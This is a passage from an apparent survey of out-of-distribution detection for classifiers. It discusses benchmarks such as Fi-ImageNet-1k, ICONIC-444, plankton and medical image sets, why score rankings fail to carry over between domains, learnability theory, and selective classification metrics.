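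A second experiment used ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so a score computed from it should do no better than chance, an AUROC of 50%. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was close to 50%. But blurred ImageNet photographs scored as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Blur and noise can therefore change the scores without any learning, though the experiment doesn't show how much they do so in a trained network.

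The lack of improvement over MSP fits the NINCO results for networks without extra pretraining, where only relative Mahalanobis distance and the cosine scores improved on MSP fairly consistently. For the pretrained vision transformer, however, Mahalanobis distance nearly halved MSP's FPR95 on NINCO. Many pretrained networks were trained on the full ImageNet, which *ICONIC-444* (2026) argues can inflate their detection results on ImageNet-OOD.

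### Fi-ImageNet-1k

The most recent of these sets, from September 2026, uses mistakes in ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the validation labels are wrong and that 3.8% of the images contain no object from any ImageNet class. Rozumnyi and colleagues took 2,597 images that Volkov's group had left without a class and tried to identify what each one shows.

Two annotators judged every image separately. For each image, they had:

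- a description by GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI
- the results of a reverse image search, which sometimes led to the original photograph
- the original ImageNet label
- the known classes that an image-text model ranked closest
- a list of known classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label

If the first two annotators agreed on an image, their verdict stood. Otherwise a third annotator joined them, and the image received a verdict only if all three agreed. They accepted an image as OOD only if they could name what it showed and no known object was visible.

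They accepted 655 images as showing no ImageNet class, found a class in 962 and could not settle the other 980. Even among the 474 images that the earlier annotators had explicitly marked as showing no ImageNet class, 42% contained one. The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set. Adding all the unsettled images would raise this to only 3.3%, so the earlier figure of 3.8% is probably a little high.

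The accepted images show 522 different things, and 58% are of animals. Just over half are close relatives of their assigned class, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Others are cruder mistakes, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool.

No classifier detects these images well. The table gives the best FPR95 among 21 scores for each network and test set:

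| Network | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | 26.3% | 35.5% | 69.2% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | 24.2% | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |

DINOv3-7B is a 6.7-billion-parameter network trained on unlabelled images. The researchers kept it fixed and trained only a last layer on ImageNet. The resulting classifier had the lowest FPR95 of any of the 30 supervised classifiers they tried, 64.4%, using relative Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features.

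Extra pretraining helps less on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on NINCO. In seven pairs of otherwise matching networks, pretraining on the full ImageNet lowered FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k by an average of 4.7 points. Switching to a better detection score also helps less. For the pretrained vision transformer, replacing MSP with Mahalanobis distance lowers FPR95 by 24 points on NINCO but only 9 on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

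Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that the OOD and ID images in Fi-ImageNet-1k went through the same collection process, so a detector gets little help from differences in style. That can't be the main reason the set is difficult, because ImageNet-OOD limits style differences almost as well and EVA02-L reaches 18.8% on it. Selection probably matters more, since ImageNet's human checkers had already judged each of the 655 images to belong to a known class. Fi-ImageNet-1k therefore tests a detector on look-alikes, and its results do not estimate how often a system would accept ordinary unfamiliar images.

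### Giving the model the missing labels

Image-text models do no better when scored using only the known class names. For SigLIP2-g, a CLIP-like model, the best such score has an FPR95 of 71.8%. Rozumnyi and colleagues then used NegLabel, which also compares each image with extra "negative" labels, and changed only the list of negative labels.

| Negative labels | FPR95, SigLIP2-g | Mean FPR95, eight models |
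|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the known classes | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 look-alikes of the known classes, suggested by GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| Both lists | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| The 522 true labels of the test images | 6.0% | 13.8% |

With the true labels, SigLIP2-g's FPR95 falls from about 51% to 6%, so the model can tell a tayra from a weasel if "tayra" is on the list. The method in this last row turns the task into ordinary classification with about 1,500 classes, and it isn't a usable detector because nobody has a list of exactly the unfamiliar things that will turn up. But the result shows that these models fail on Fi-ImageNet-1k mainly because they aren't given the right labels, not because their features are too crude.

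Dictionary words unlike the known classes help little with close relatives such as the tayra. Look-alikes do better on these relatives but much worse on the iNaturalist plants, where the mean FPR95 was 40.4% with look-alikes and 1.2% with dictionary words. On NINCO, the combined list did best, at 40.7%. GPT-5.4 also supplied some of the evidence the annotators used to name the test images, so its suggestions may match those names slightly better than they would match names from another source.

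### Did the training labels teach the same mistakes?

If the ImageNet training set contains tayras labelled as weasels, a classifier trained on it was trained to accept tayras, so a tayra isn't strictly OOD for that classifier. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes that ImageNet's creators used the same procedure for the training and validation sets, so the training set probably contains similar mistakes. At the validation set's rate of 1.3%, each class in the training set would contain about 17 such images.

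Nobody has counted the wrong labels in ImageNet's training set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes an automatic check in which about 90% of the training labels matched a model's predictions. This check reveals little about consistent labelling errors, since a model that has learned such an error will predict the same wrong label. Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation set and make no claim about the training set.

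Their results suggest that classifiers learn ImageNet's labelling errors. When they switched from the old labels to the corrected ones, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 rose by 5.1 points, but that of EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet, rose by only 0.05. Their figures imply that EVA-02 had given the original, wrong label to at least a third of the 4,150 images they moved to another class. Some of these errors could come from confusion between similar classes. The images also show known classes, so they aren't OOD. The label-noise experiments of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues have the same limitation, because they only swapped labels among known classes.

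The image-text models provide evidence that training labels are not the whole explanation. They had no ImageNet-specific training, yet without negative labels they accept at least 71.8% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. Look-alikes are evidently hard even for a model that never learned ImageNet's labeling errors. A direct test would be to remove training images of the 522 things, retrain a classifier and check whether its FPR95 falls.

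### A trained class left among the unknown ones

In the cases above, known objects got into the test images. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a related error, labeling a whole trained class as OOD. Balachandran was testing a score that measures how a document classifier's features change when parts of the network are switched off. With memos, a trained class, labeled as OOD, the score's AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance.

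The classifier and the detector had both been trained on the same memos, so the detector scored memos as more familiar than new documents from the other classes. After Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the AUROC was 91.1%. With plain Mahalanobis distance, it rose from 55.5% to 93.7%, so the fault was not specific to one score.

He proposes a warning sign that does not require retraining the classifier. A simple supervised model, trained with the labels, should separate a leaked class from the others almost perfectly, because the classifier has learned to do so, while unsupervised scores should fail on it. His rule flags a test if the supervised AUROC is at least 95% and the best unsupervised AUROC is below 65%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, the rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean tests.

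A more reliable check is to leave the suspect class out of the detector's reference data and see whether the AUROC rises. In the same 20 cases, the best unsupervised AUROC ranged from 25% to 78% with the class included and from 81% to 100% without it.

Balachandran also applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of classifier and OOD set. It flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 on a ResNet-50, which is a hard test but has no leak. He did not examine the ImageNet benchmarks. Leaks are unlikely between separate datasets, because the OOD images were never part of the training data. The risk is greater when a designer holds out classes from a single dataset, as in many text and open-set tests.

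*Testing the Test* (2026) shows that scores can also rank familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the wrong order when a held-out class overlaps with the others in feature space, even if nobody trained on that class. It measures the overlap as the share of each input's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. Balachandran found that this measure separated his 52 leaked and clean tests no better than chance, because a leaked class usually forms a tight cluster of its own and its neighbours look normal.

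## Tests on industrial, biological and medical images

Most of the test images so far are photographs from the web, whose source can reveal that they are out-of-distribution, or which can contain known objects. Images from a working instrument can avoid both problems, because one camera can record the known and unknown items in the same way. Three benchmarks use images from a sorting machine, a plankton camera and medical equipment, and their rankings of the scores differ sharply from the ranking on ImageNet.

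### Food and foreign objects in a sorting machine

*ICONIC-444*, from January 2026, has 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of small objects, including wheat grains, almonds, glass shards and cigarette butts. A prototype industrial sorting machine took all the images. The objects slide down a chute and fall against a blue light past a camera, which records each one only once.

The researchers ran one class at a time and cleaned the machine between runs. In a check of 63,936 images, inspectors found an unexpected object in only 25. Because the researchers recorded the classes separately, a network could learn small differences in lighting between sessions. To test for this, they masked the almonds and trained a network on the backgrounds alone. It reached 18.8% accuracy on seven classes, and its training loss stayed near the level of guessing.

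There are four reference tasks:

| Task | Known classes | Training images | Near-OOD classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almond | 7 | 9,400 | 380 |
| Wheat | 12 | 83,200 | 375 |
| Kernels | 29 | 365,300 | 358 |
| Food-grade | 324 | 291,600 | 63 |

The benchmark grades its OOD images by content:

- Near-OOD images show food that is not in the task. For Food-grade, this means damaged or substandard items and nut shells.
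- Far-OOD images show 51 kinds of non-food object, such as glass and stones.
- Extreme-OOD images come from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures.
- Synthetic-OOD images are 25 kinds of artificial picture, such as noise and plain colours, which imitate camera faults and corrupted data.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 and a small transformer three times on each task and ran 22 post-hoc scores. They tuned the adjustable scores on six further non-food classes. Besides FPR95 they report FPR99, the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 99% of ID images, because a food company can rarely afford to discard 5% of its good product. These are averages over all tasks and networks for six of the scores:

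| Score | Near, FPR95 | Near, FPR99 | Far, FPR95 | Far, FPR99 | Extreme, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 54.6% | 19.8% | 36.9% | 0.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8% | 65.5% | 33.6% | 57.9% | 18.9% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 66.8% | 32.4% | 56.6% | 15.9% |
| SCALE | 60.9% | 80.7% | 46.6% | 70.2% | 52.7% |
| ATS | 66.3% | 80.8% | 48.9% | 68.0% | 0.8% |
| MSP | 68.8% | 87.8% | 60.7% | 82.5% | 57.2% |

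GRAM is the best-performing score in every group, but a sorting machine that used it and kept 99% of the good product would still let through more than a third of the non-food objects. On the Almond task with a ResNet-18, GRAM accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts at the 95% threshold.

ATS sets a separate softmax temperature for each image from the activations of several layers. It ranks second when the four groups get equal weight, because of its results on the extreme and synthetic images. On near-OOD food its AUROC is 76.4%, below the 79.9% of MSP. The average is a poor guide for an operator because it includes images, such as landscapes, that are unlikely to appear in the chute. The team that built the benchmark also developed ATS.

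The ranking of the scores changes with the task, though GRAM does well on all four tasks. ViM, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance far outperform the logit scores on Almond, but their lead shrinks on tasks with more classes. On Food-grade, scores that reshape activations or weights, such as ReAct, ASH and DICE, outperform all three.

Detection also improves overall as the number of known classes grows, the opposite of what Huang and Li found on ImageNet. The amount of training data may explain part of this. Food-grade has 31 times as many training images as Almond, and removing training images from the Almond task made detection worse.

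The results also change with larger networks. On Almond, the near-OOD FPR95 of ViM was 84.1% with a small ConvNeXt trained from scratch and 30.7% with one pretrained on ImageNet. GRAM's FPR95 barely changed on near-OOD images, from 35.0% to 36.7%, but worsened from 22.4% to 40.2% on far-OOD images. GRAM's lead therefore depends on the network, and an operator who starts from a pretrained ConvNeXt may do better with ViM.

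Without training on the almonds, CLIP labelled 20.3% of them correctly, and better prompts raised this only to 34.7%. Its MCM score had an AUROC of 43.7% on near-OOD food and 22.9% on the extreme images, so it usually rated ordinary web photographs as more in-distribution than almonds. A score based on matching images to class names can't work when the model hasn't learned what those classes look like.

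### Plankton and other wildlife

In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) divided a public collection of images from Daya Bay, in southern China, by their relevance to monitoring. The 54 known classes include jellyfish and other species that can clog the water intakes of power stations. The near-OOD group has 26 kinds of plankton that are rarer or less important. One far-OOD group has 12 kinds of clutter from the same waters, such as bubbles and body fragments, and the other has seven standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

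Of the 22 scores, ViM did best overall, with an AUROC of 96.3% on near-OOD plankton and 97.6% on bubbles and particles. Its lead on the plankton was small, since 11 other scores reached at least 94%, including MSP with 94.4%. At the stricter 99% threshold, the energy score accepted fewer near-OOD images than ViM (57.5% against 64.3%).

The scores differed more on the bubbles, where Mahalanobis distance reached 96.7%, MSP 93.5% and energy 87.5%. MSP and energy thus detected the supposedly distant clutter less well than unfamiliar plankton. The standard sets were much too easy for the best scores, as ViM and Mahalanobis distance separated them almost perfectly.

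These comparisons are flawed because Han and colleagues trained nine networks and reported each score on whichever network gave it the best test results. ViM's two figures come from different networks, but an operator would have to choose one network. Small gaps between the scores therefore mean little.

FPR95 also depends heavily here on which class is treated as positive. For OpenMax on near-OOD plankton, it is 89.0% when ID images are the positives and 17.3% when OOD images are.

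Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, found that MSP had the highest AUROC on three other plankton collections, from 88.3% to 91.6%. They compared it with energy, Mahalanobis distance and distances to class means, but not ViM, on a pretrained network in which they trained only the last layer. Their results conflict less with the earlier study's than the two papers' conclusions suggest, because most of their unfamiliar images show living things, and MSP also beat Mahalanobis distance on the near-OOD plankton of Daya Bay.

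The same study asks what rejection does to the counts that ecologists need. Unfamiliar items tend to end up in particular known classes. Bivalves, for example, mostly received the label for gastropods, so a water sample full of bivalves would look like a bloom of gastropods. Rejecting too much causes the reverse error, in which common species seem to vanish. The researchers measure both with

distortion = ½ × (sum of |estimated share − true share| over all known classes and "unknown")

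A distortion of 0.2 means that a fifth of the estimated community is in the wrong place. For MSP on the main collection, a threshold set to reject 95% of unfamiliar items gave a distortion of 0.70, nearly all of it because the system rejected known plankton. A threshold set to accept 95% of known plankton gave 0.14, and one chosen to minimise distortion on simulated samples gave 0.12. The best threshold depends on the share of unfamiliar items, which the researchers set themselves, mostly at between 0% and 40%.

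Insects pose a similar problem, because unknown species can share wing shapes, textures and colours with known ones, as *CUBE* (2026) notes. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups unfamiliar insects by how closely they are related to known moths: same genus, same family, another family of moths and butterflies, or not a moth at all. The benchmark also has a test set of species that are probably new to science, according to *TerraIncognita* (2025). *Open-Insect* compares 38 methods, including some that train on extra data, and finds that simple post-hoc scores remain a strong baseline.

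### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* combines 14 data sets into three benchmarks, each with its own classifier. It tests covariate shift separately instead of counting the altered images as in-distribution, because a hospital may want a warning when the scanner changes.

| Classifier's task | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find dividing cells in tissue slides | Other scanners | Other cancers, some of them in dogs | Other kinds of cell sample |
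| Name the instrument in gallbladder surgery | Smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing in brain MRI | Another scanner or MRI setting | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | Hearts and abdomens |

Scores that lead on ImageNet do badly on these images. Averaged over the three near-OOD groups, SCALE has an AUROC of 59.7%, ASH 57.6% and MSP 53.2%, while ViM reaches 80.7%. In the surgery benchmark, the logit scores often do worse than chance. The classifier gave "grasper" an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments that it labelled as graspers.

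The multi-layer Mahalanobis score comes first by a wide margin, with 96.1%, although it did worse than chance on near-OOD images in OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 test. It had an advantage because the researchers fitted its layer weights on held-out images from the same near-OOD collections they used for testing, as Lee and colleagues had done with LSUN and SVHN.

The score also seems to depend mainly on the equipment used. It separated a canine cancer from the training data almost perfectly when the slides came from another scanner and laboratory, but did much worse on another human cancer whose slides came from the same scanner and laboratory as the training data. *OpenMIBOOD* warns that the score's results may be misleading.

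Some of the apparent failures are debatable. The surgery classifier labelled the bowel polyp images "no instrument" with very high confidence, but only ten of the 1,000 images contain an instrument, so that label is nearly always correct. The slides of other cancers also contain dividing cells and their lookalikes, which are the classes the network had learned. The benchmark defines OOD more broadly, so that a change of organ or tissue is enough, and a classifier's confidence is poor evidence of such a change.

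The ID test sets are also small. The brain benchmark has 181 ID scans, so about nine of them determine the 95% threshold. The surgery benchmark has 427 ID images, all from one operation that the network had not seen in training, and a different operation might have given quite different results. The researchers also trained only one network per benchmark.

### Do the rankings carry over?

The next table gives near-OOD AUROCs for eight scores. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K columns repeat the OpenOOD v1.5 results, and the medical column averages the three benchmarks. *ICONIC-444* tests two versions of ASH, and the table shows the better one.

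| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K | ICONIC-444 | Plankton | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 88.7% | 72.1% | 85.5% | 96.3% | 80.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 71.1% | 84.3% | 94.9% | 71.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 77.0% | 83.0% | 94.5% | 63.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 55.4% | 82.3% | 93.4% | 78.6% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 74.8% | 83.8% | 94.2% | 54.2% |
| MSP | 88.0% | 76.0% | 79.9% | 94.4% | 53.2% |
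| Energy | 87.6% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 94.7% | 48.8% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.2% | 78.9% | 91.9% | 57.6% |

ViM ranks sixth of the eight methods on ImageNet and first in all three field columns. ASH ranks first on ImageNet but fifth or lower in the field columns. The ImageNet column has a rank correlation of −0.5 with ICONIC-444, −0.3 with plankton and −0.5 with the medical images. The corresponding correlations for CIFAR-10 are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. With only eight scores, most of these correlations could arise by chance, but they give no reason to expect the ImageNet ranking to hold on field data.

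Both *ICONIC-444* and *OpenMIBOOD* suggest that industrial and medical images favour feature-based scores because they vary less than web photographs. The spread of pixel intensities is about 0.15 in the industrial sorting images and two of the medical sets, compared with 0.23 in ImageNet. Known classes would then form tighter clusters, making distances to them more informative. In support of this, *ICONIC-444* reports that the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them is 3.67 for its own images and 1.31 for ImageNet.

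However, that ratio of 3.67 comes from the Food-grade task, where ReAct and ASH overtook nearest neighbours and ViM. The camera and background are the same in all four tasks, so they can't explain why the order changed. The number of classes is a more likely explanation. The medical classifiers have two to seven classes, and CIFAR-10, whose ranking carries over better, has ten. The networks also differ, and the ResNet-50 used for the ImageNet results suits ASH and similar scores. No study has varied these factors one at a time on field images.

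### Rejections in working systems

These tests are more realistic than tests with landscape photographs because they use a single camera, closely related classes and plausible OOD images, but people still chose the OOD images and their proportions. In the medical benchmarks, the average OOD or shifted set is 3 to 59 times as large as the ID set, whereas *OpenMIBOOD* points out that clinics see mostly familiar inputs. Han and colleagues say that clutter makes up the vast majority of images from plankton cameras. Neither paper gives the rate of OOD inputs in practice, which is needed to work out what share of a system's rejections would be correct.

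No published study appears to have counted the rejections of a system in operation and checked how many were right. The nearest is *End-to-End Segmentation and Classification of Zooplankton Using Shadowgraphy and Convolutional Neural Networks*, which ran a classifier on new video from the Gulf of Mexico with a confidence threshold of 70%. Debris and noise that passed the threshold were the main source of error and inflated the counts of organisms by roughly 25%. The researchers argue that trends over time remain valid because the share of debris stays about the same within one body of water, but that assumption would fail if a storm stirred up sediment.

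Other field projects describe the problem without measuring it. *Integrating Machine Learning with Flow-Imaging Microscopy for Automated Monitoring of Algal Blooms* reports a classifier that was 95% accurate on known classes but performed poorly on new particles, so it needed close human supervision. In *High throughput in situ imaging reveals widely occurring diel vertical migration*, researchers set confidence thresholds by mixing unclassifiable images into the labelled ones, again in a proportion chosen by hand.

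Measuring this in the field would mean labelling a random sample of the accepted inputs as well as the rejected ones. When OOD inputs are rare, this takes a lot of labelling. If 0.2% of accepted inputs are OOD, an expert who checks 1,000 of them will find about two. The work would also need repeating, because a system's surroundings can change after its release. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that monitoring has to continue for as long as the system runs.

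## Do the scores measure unfamiliarity at all?

The ranking of the scores has changed almost every time the network or test data changed. Li and colleagues argue that a better score won't fix this, because none of the scores measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A logit score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label applies, and a feature score measures how unusual the input's features are. Either can mislead even when the classifier has learned its own task perfectly.

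### Unsure, unusual and unfamiliar

The simplest demonstration is a small network trained to tell cars from trucks. It labels dogs as trucks, and its confidence in these labels has nearly the same distribution as its confidence about real trucks, so a confidence threshold can't separate dogs from trucks. In a second demonstration, a ResNet-18 learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs largely overlap those for cats, because its training didn't require it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

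Networks with two or three classes can manage with very crude features, so the evidence from ImageNet matters more. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, such as a desk with a laptop and a mouse on it. Li and colleagues used human annotations of how many labels fit each photograph and found that networks are much less certain about these images than about other ImageNet images. Logit scores separated these multi-object images from ImageNet-OOD, whose photographs come from the same source, with an AUROC of only about 60%. The multi-object images are in-distribution by any definition. How much they lower a detector's overall AUROC depends on how common they are.

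The opposite error is being confident about unfamiliar images. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. Logit scores performed at about chance level on the "striped" pictures in Textures, but many of those pictures show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class, so some of the confidence is justified. Some other figures are also unusually high. Li and colleagues report an FPR95 of 70.0% on iNaturalist with a ResNet-50 and the maximum logit, while *One Model, Many Behaviors* found less than half that with the original training recipe, though more with a modern one. Different weights or different pictures could explain the gap.

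For text, Li and colleagues tested BART, a pretrained language model, after training it on MNLI. Four logit scores had FPR95s of 95.0% to 95.7% on SNLI, about what random scores would get. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it looks, because SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI. That makes it a background shift, and under the narrow definition of OOD a detector should accept these inputs. On QNLI, which is adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the FPR95 is above 92% in the paper's text but 83% to 88% in its table.

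### What a linear reader can find

To test feature-based scores in general, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has, and tested it on other images from the same sets. They call 1 minus its AUROC the irreducible error, by which they mean that no feature-based score could avoid it. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was over 5% even for the largest DINOv2 model, pretrained on internet-scale data.

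The figure means that the linear classifier ranks about one pair of images in 20 wrongly, not that it misjudges one image in 20. It is also not a true limit, because a nearest-neighbour score could in principle beat the linear classifier. For example, if a single feature is −1 or 1 for familiar inputs and 0 for unfamiliar ones, no linear classifier can rank the two groups better than chance, but the distance to the nearest training example separates them perfectly. However, none of the six scores that Li and colleagues tried on their larger models beat the linear classifier.

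The gap between those scores and the linear reader is the stronger part of the evidence, because it shows that the features contain information the scores don't use. Li and colleagues reduced the features to their main directions of variation, using the OOD data to choose how many to keep, and raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which use only ID data to determine what to ignore, recovered little or none of the loss on vision transformers.

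Balachandran, who discusses the argument, found a similar gap. In 19 tests without leaked classes, a linear reader given the labels reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no unsupervised detector came close overall. He calls his findings complementary, since a benchmark's designer can remove leaked classes, but the gap remained after he had done so. *Beyond the Class Subspace* offers an explanation for classifiers trained on data from a single domain. Training compresses their features into the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses those that would reveal a change of domain. Its remedy is to train the classifier to imitate some of DINOv2's features as well, so the missing information comes from a network trained on far more than the known classes.

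No published paper appears to dispute the central claim directly, but a score can be useful without measuring the right quantity. At an FPR95 of 66.5%, MSP rejects about a third of the unfamiliar images while also rejecting 5% of the familiar ones, and ViM detected unfamiliar plankton with an AUROC of 96.3%. Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many classes because it generally improves detection. Their argument rules out a guarantee that a score will work on untested kinds of input, but it doesn't show that the whole approach is mistaken.

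### Four proposed remedies

Li and colleagues object to using uncertainty about the network's parameters, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, to identify unfamiliar inputs, as many researchers have hoped to do. They argue that this uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited ID data, the parameters would be certain and the disagreement would vanish, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. When they trained a last layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as they added training data, and approached that of a single network with no estimate of parameter uncertainty.

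The objection holds for a single linear layer on fixed features, where enough varied data determine every weight. But in a deep network, many parameter settings can agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere, so even unlimited in-distribution data may not remove their disagreement about unfamiliar inputs. In practice, ensembles help only a little, adding one or two AUROC points in the SNGP trials.

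Outlier exposure can make a classifier less accurate, which detection benchmarks don't measure. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers from 597 ImageNet classes. The outliers improved detection on most test sets with new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But accuracy on altered images of the known classes fell by more than 10%, and accuracy on ordinary test images fell too. A network trained to give low confidence on a wide range of pictures can also give low confidence on blurred or restyled pictures that it would otherwise label correctly. This result comes from one network and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may differ with others.

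Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A fourth idea is to model the probability density of the familiar inputs and reject those with a low density. The best possible ranking, however, depends on a ratio:

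(density of x among OOD inputs) / (density of x among ID inputs)

The best score depends on how unfamiliar inputs are distributed, which can't be learned from the training data. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking inputs by the true density of the familiar ones gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong density model centred far to the left of 0 ranks inputs almost exactly from left to right, which gives 92.1%, the best possible result. Density would be the right score if unfamiliar inputs were spread evenly over the input space. But inputs spread evenly in pixel space are not spread evenly in feature space, so even this assumption requires choosing how to represent the inputs.

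### When detection is learnable

These objections concern particular methods. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends their 2022 paper on whether any method could succeed after seeing only familiar data. In their simplest setting, the goal is to minimise risk, which, like detection error, is the average of the error rates on ID and OOD inputs, weighted by their shares. Detection is learnable for a collection of ID and OOD distribution pairs if one algorithm, given enough ID examples, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable risk for every pair. Ordinary classification can be learnable for all possible distributions, but Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable for all possible pairs.

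Detection can be impossible to learn when the ID and OOD distributions overlap. If an input could come from either, the best decision depends on how often it occurs among OOD inputs, which the training data doesn't determine. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be impossible even when the distributions don't overlap. For ordinary fully connected networks and non-overlapping distributions, they find that detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so the theorem gives no practical assurance. They add that detection is learnable when the OOD images clearly differ from the ID images in both content and style, which fits the better results on far-OOD data.

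Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are somewhat more optimistic. They distinguish a stronger guarantee, where the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is known in advance, from a weaker one, where the algorithm always finishes with a good detector but the number of examples isn't known beforehand. All the rows below assume that the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap.

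| Further assumption | Weaker guarantee | Stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ separates ID from OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| The ID or the OOD density is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| The ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The ID region is convex and ID inputs have a density | Yes | No |

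The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Without a further assumption, unfamiliar inputs can always lie between the training examples in a finite sample.

A gap solves this problem. Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure accepts an input only if it can't be OOD in any situation consistent with the training data. With a known gap τ, the procedure becomes a simple rule:

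accept x if some training example lies within a distance τ of it

This rule uses the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a fixed threshold. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training examples cover more of the ID region.

Filling the region can take very many examples. Suppose the ID region is a cube with sides of length 1 and τ is 0.1. If we divide the cube into cells so small that any two points in a cell are within 0.1 of each other, one training example per cell is enough. This takes ten cells in one dimension and 10^15 in ten dimensions. A ResNet-18's feature space has 512 dimensions, but real features occupy only a small part of it, which is presumably why nearest-neighbour scores work at all with 50,000 training images.

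The convex case fits classifiers less well. In that case, the general procedure accepts everything in the region spanned by the training examples. The features of a trained classifier form separate clusters, and the region includes the gaps between them, where unfamiliar inputs often fall, as Uppaal and colleagues found for text.

For a score computed from a classifier's features, the theorems also require a gap between ID and OOD inputs in those features. Dogs and cats may be well separated as images, but their features overlapped in the ResNet-18 trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. The assumption that makes detection learnable therefore fails for any score computed from those features. Nobody can verify the assumption from ID data alone, so tests with unfamiliar inputs are still needed.

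### Rejecting mistakes instead

Another response is to change the detector's aim to rejecting inputs the classifier would get wrong, since most papers justify OOD detection by the need to avoid wrong predictions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* makes this case for image classifiers, and Guerin, Delmas and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make it for monitors of safety-critical systems.

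Under this aim, a detector should accept a blurred dog that the classifier labels "dog" and reject a sharp photograph of a dog that it labels "cat". If the classifier has no class that covers kettles, the detector should also reject every kettle, since any label would be wrong. New classes are therefore one of several sources of failure. The two aims differ on misclassified images of known classes, which an OOD benchmark rewards a detector for accepting, and on altered images that the classifier still labels correctly.

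A selective classifier is one that may decline to answer, and researchers describe it by its coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk as the average loss on the accepted inputs, which is usually the share of them it labels wrongly. Raising the score threshold for accepting an input reduces coverage and, if the score is good, selective risk too. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

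In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) prefer AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. Generalised risk is the number of accepted failures divided by the total number of inputs, rather than by the number accepted.

Suppose that a classifier receives five inputs. It labels three known inputs correctly ("right") and one incorrectly ("wrong"), and the fifth belongs to a new class ("new"). Three invented scores rank them as follows, from most to least familiar:

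| Score | Ranking | AUROC for OOD | AUROC for failures | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong, right, right, right, new | 100% | 50% | 49.7% | 24.0% |
| B | right, right, new, right, wrong | 50% | 83% | 19.7% | 16.0% |
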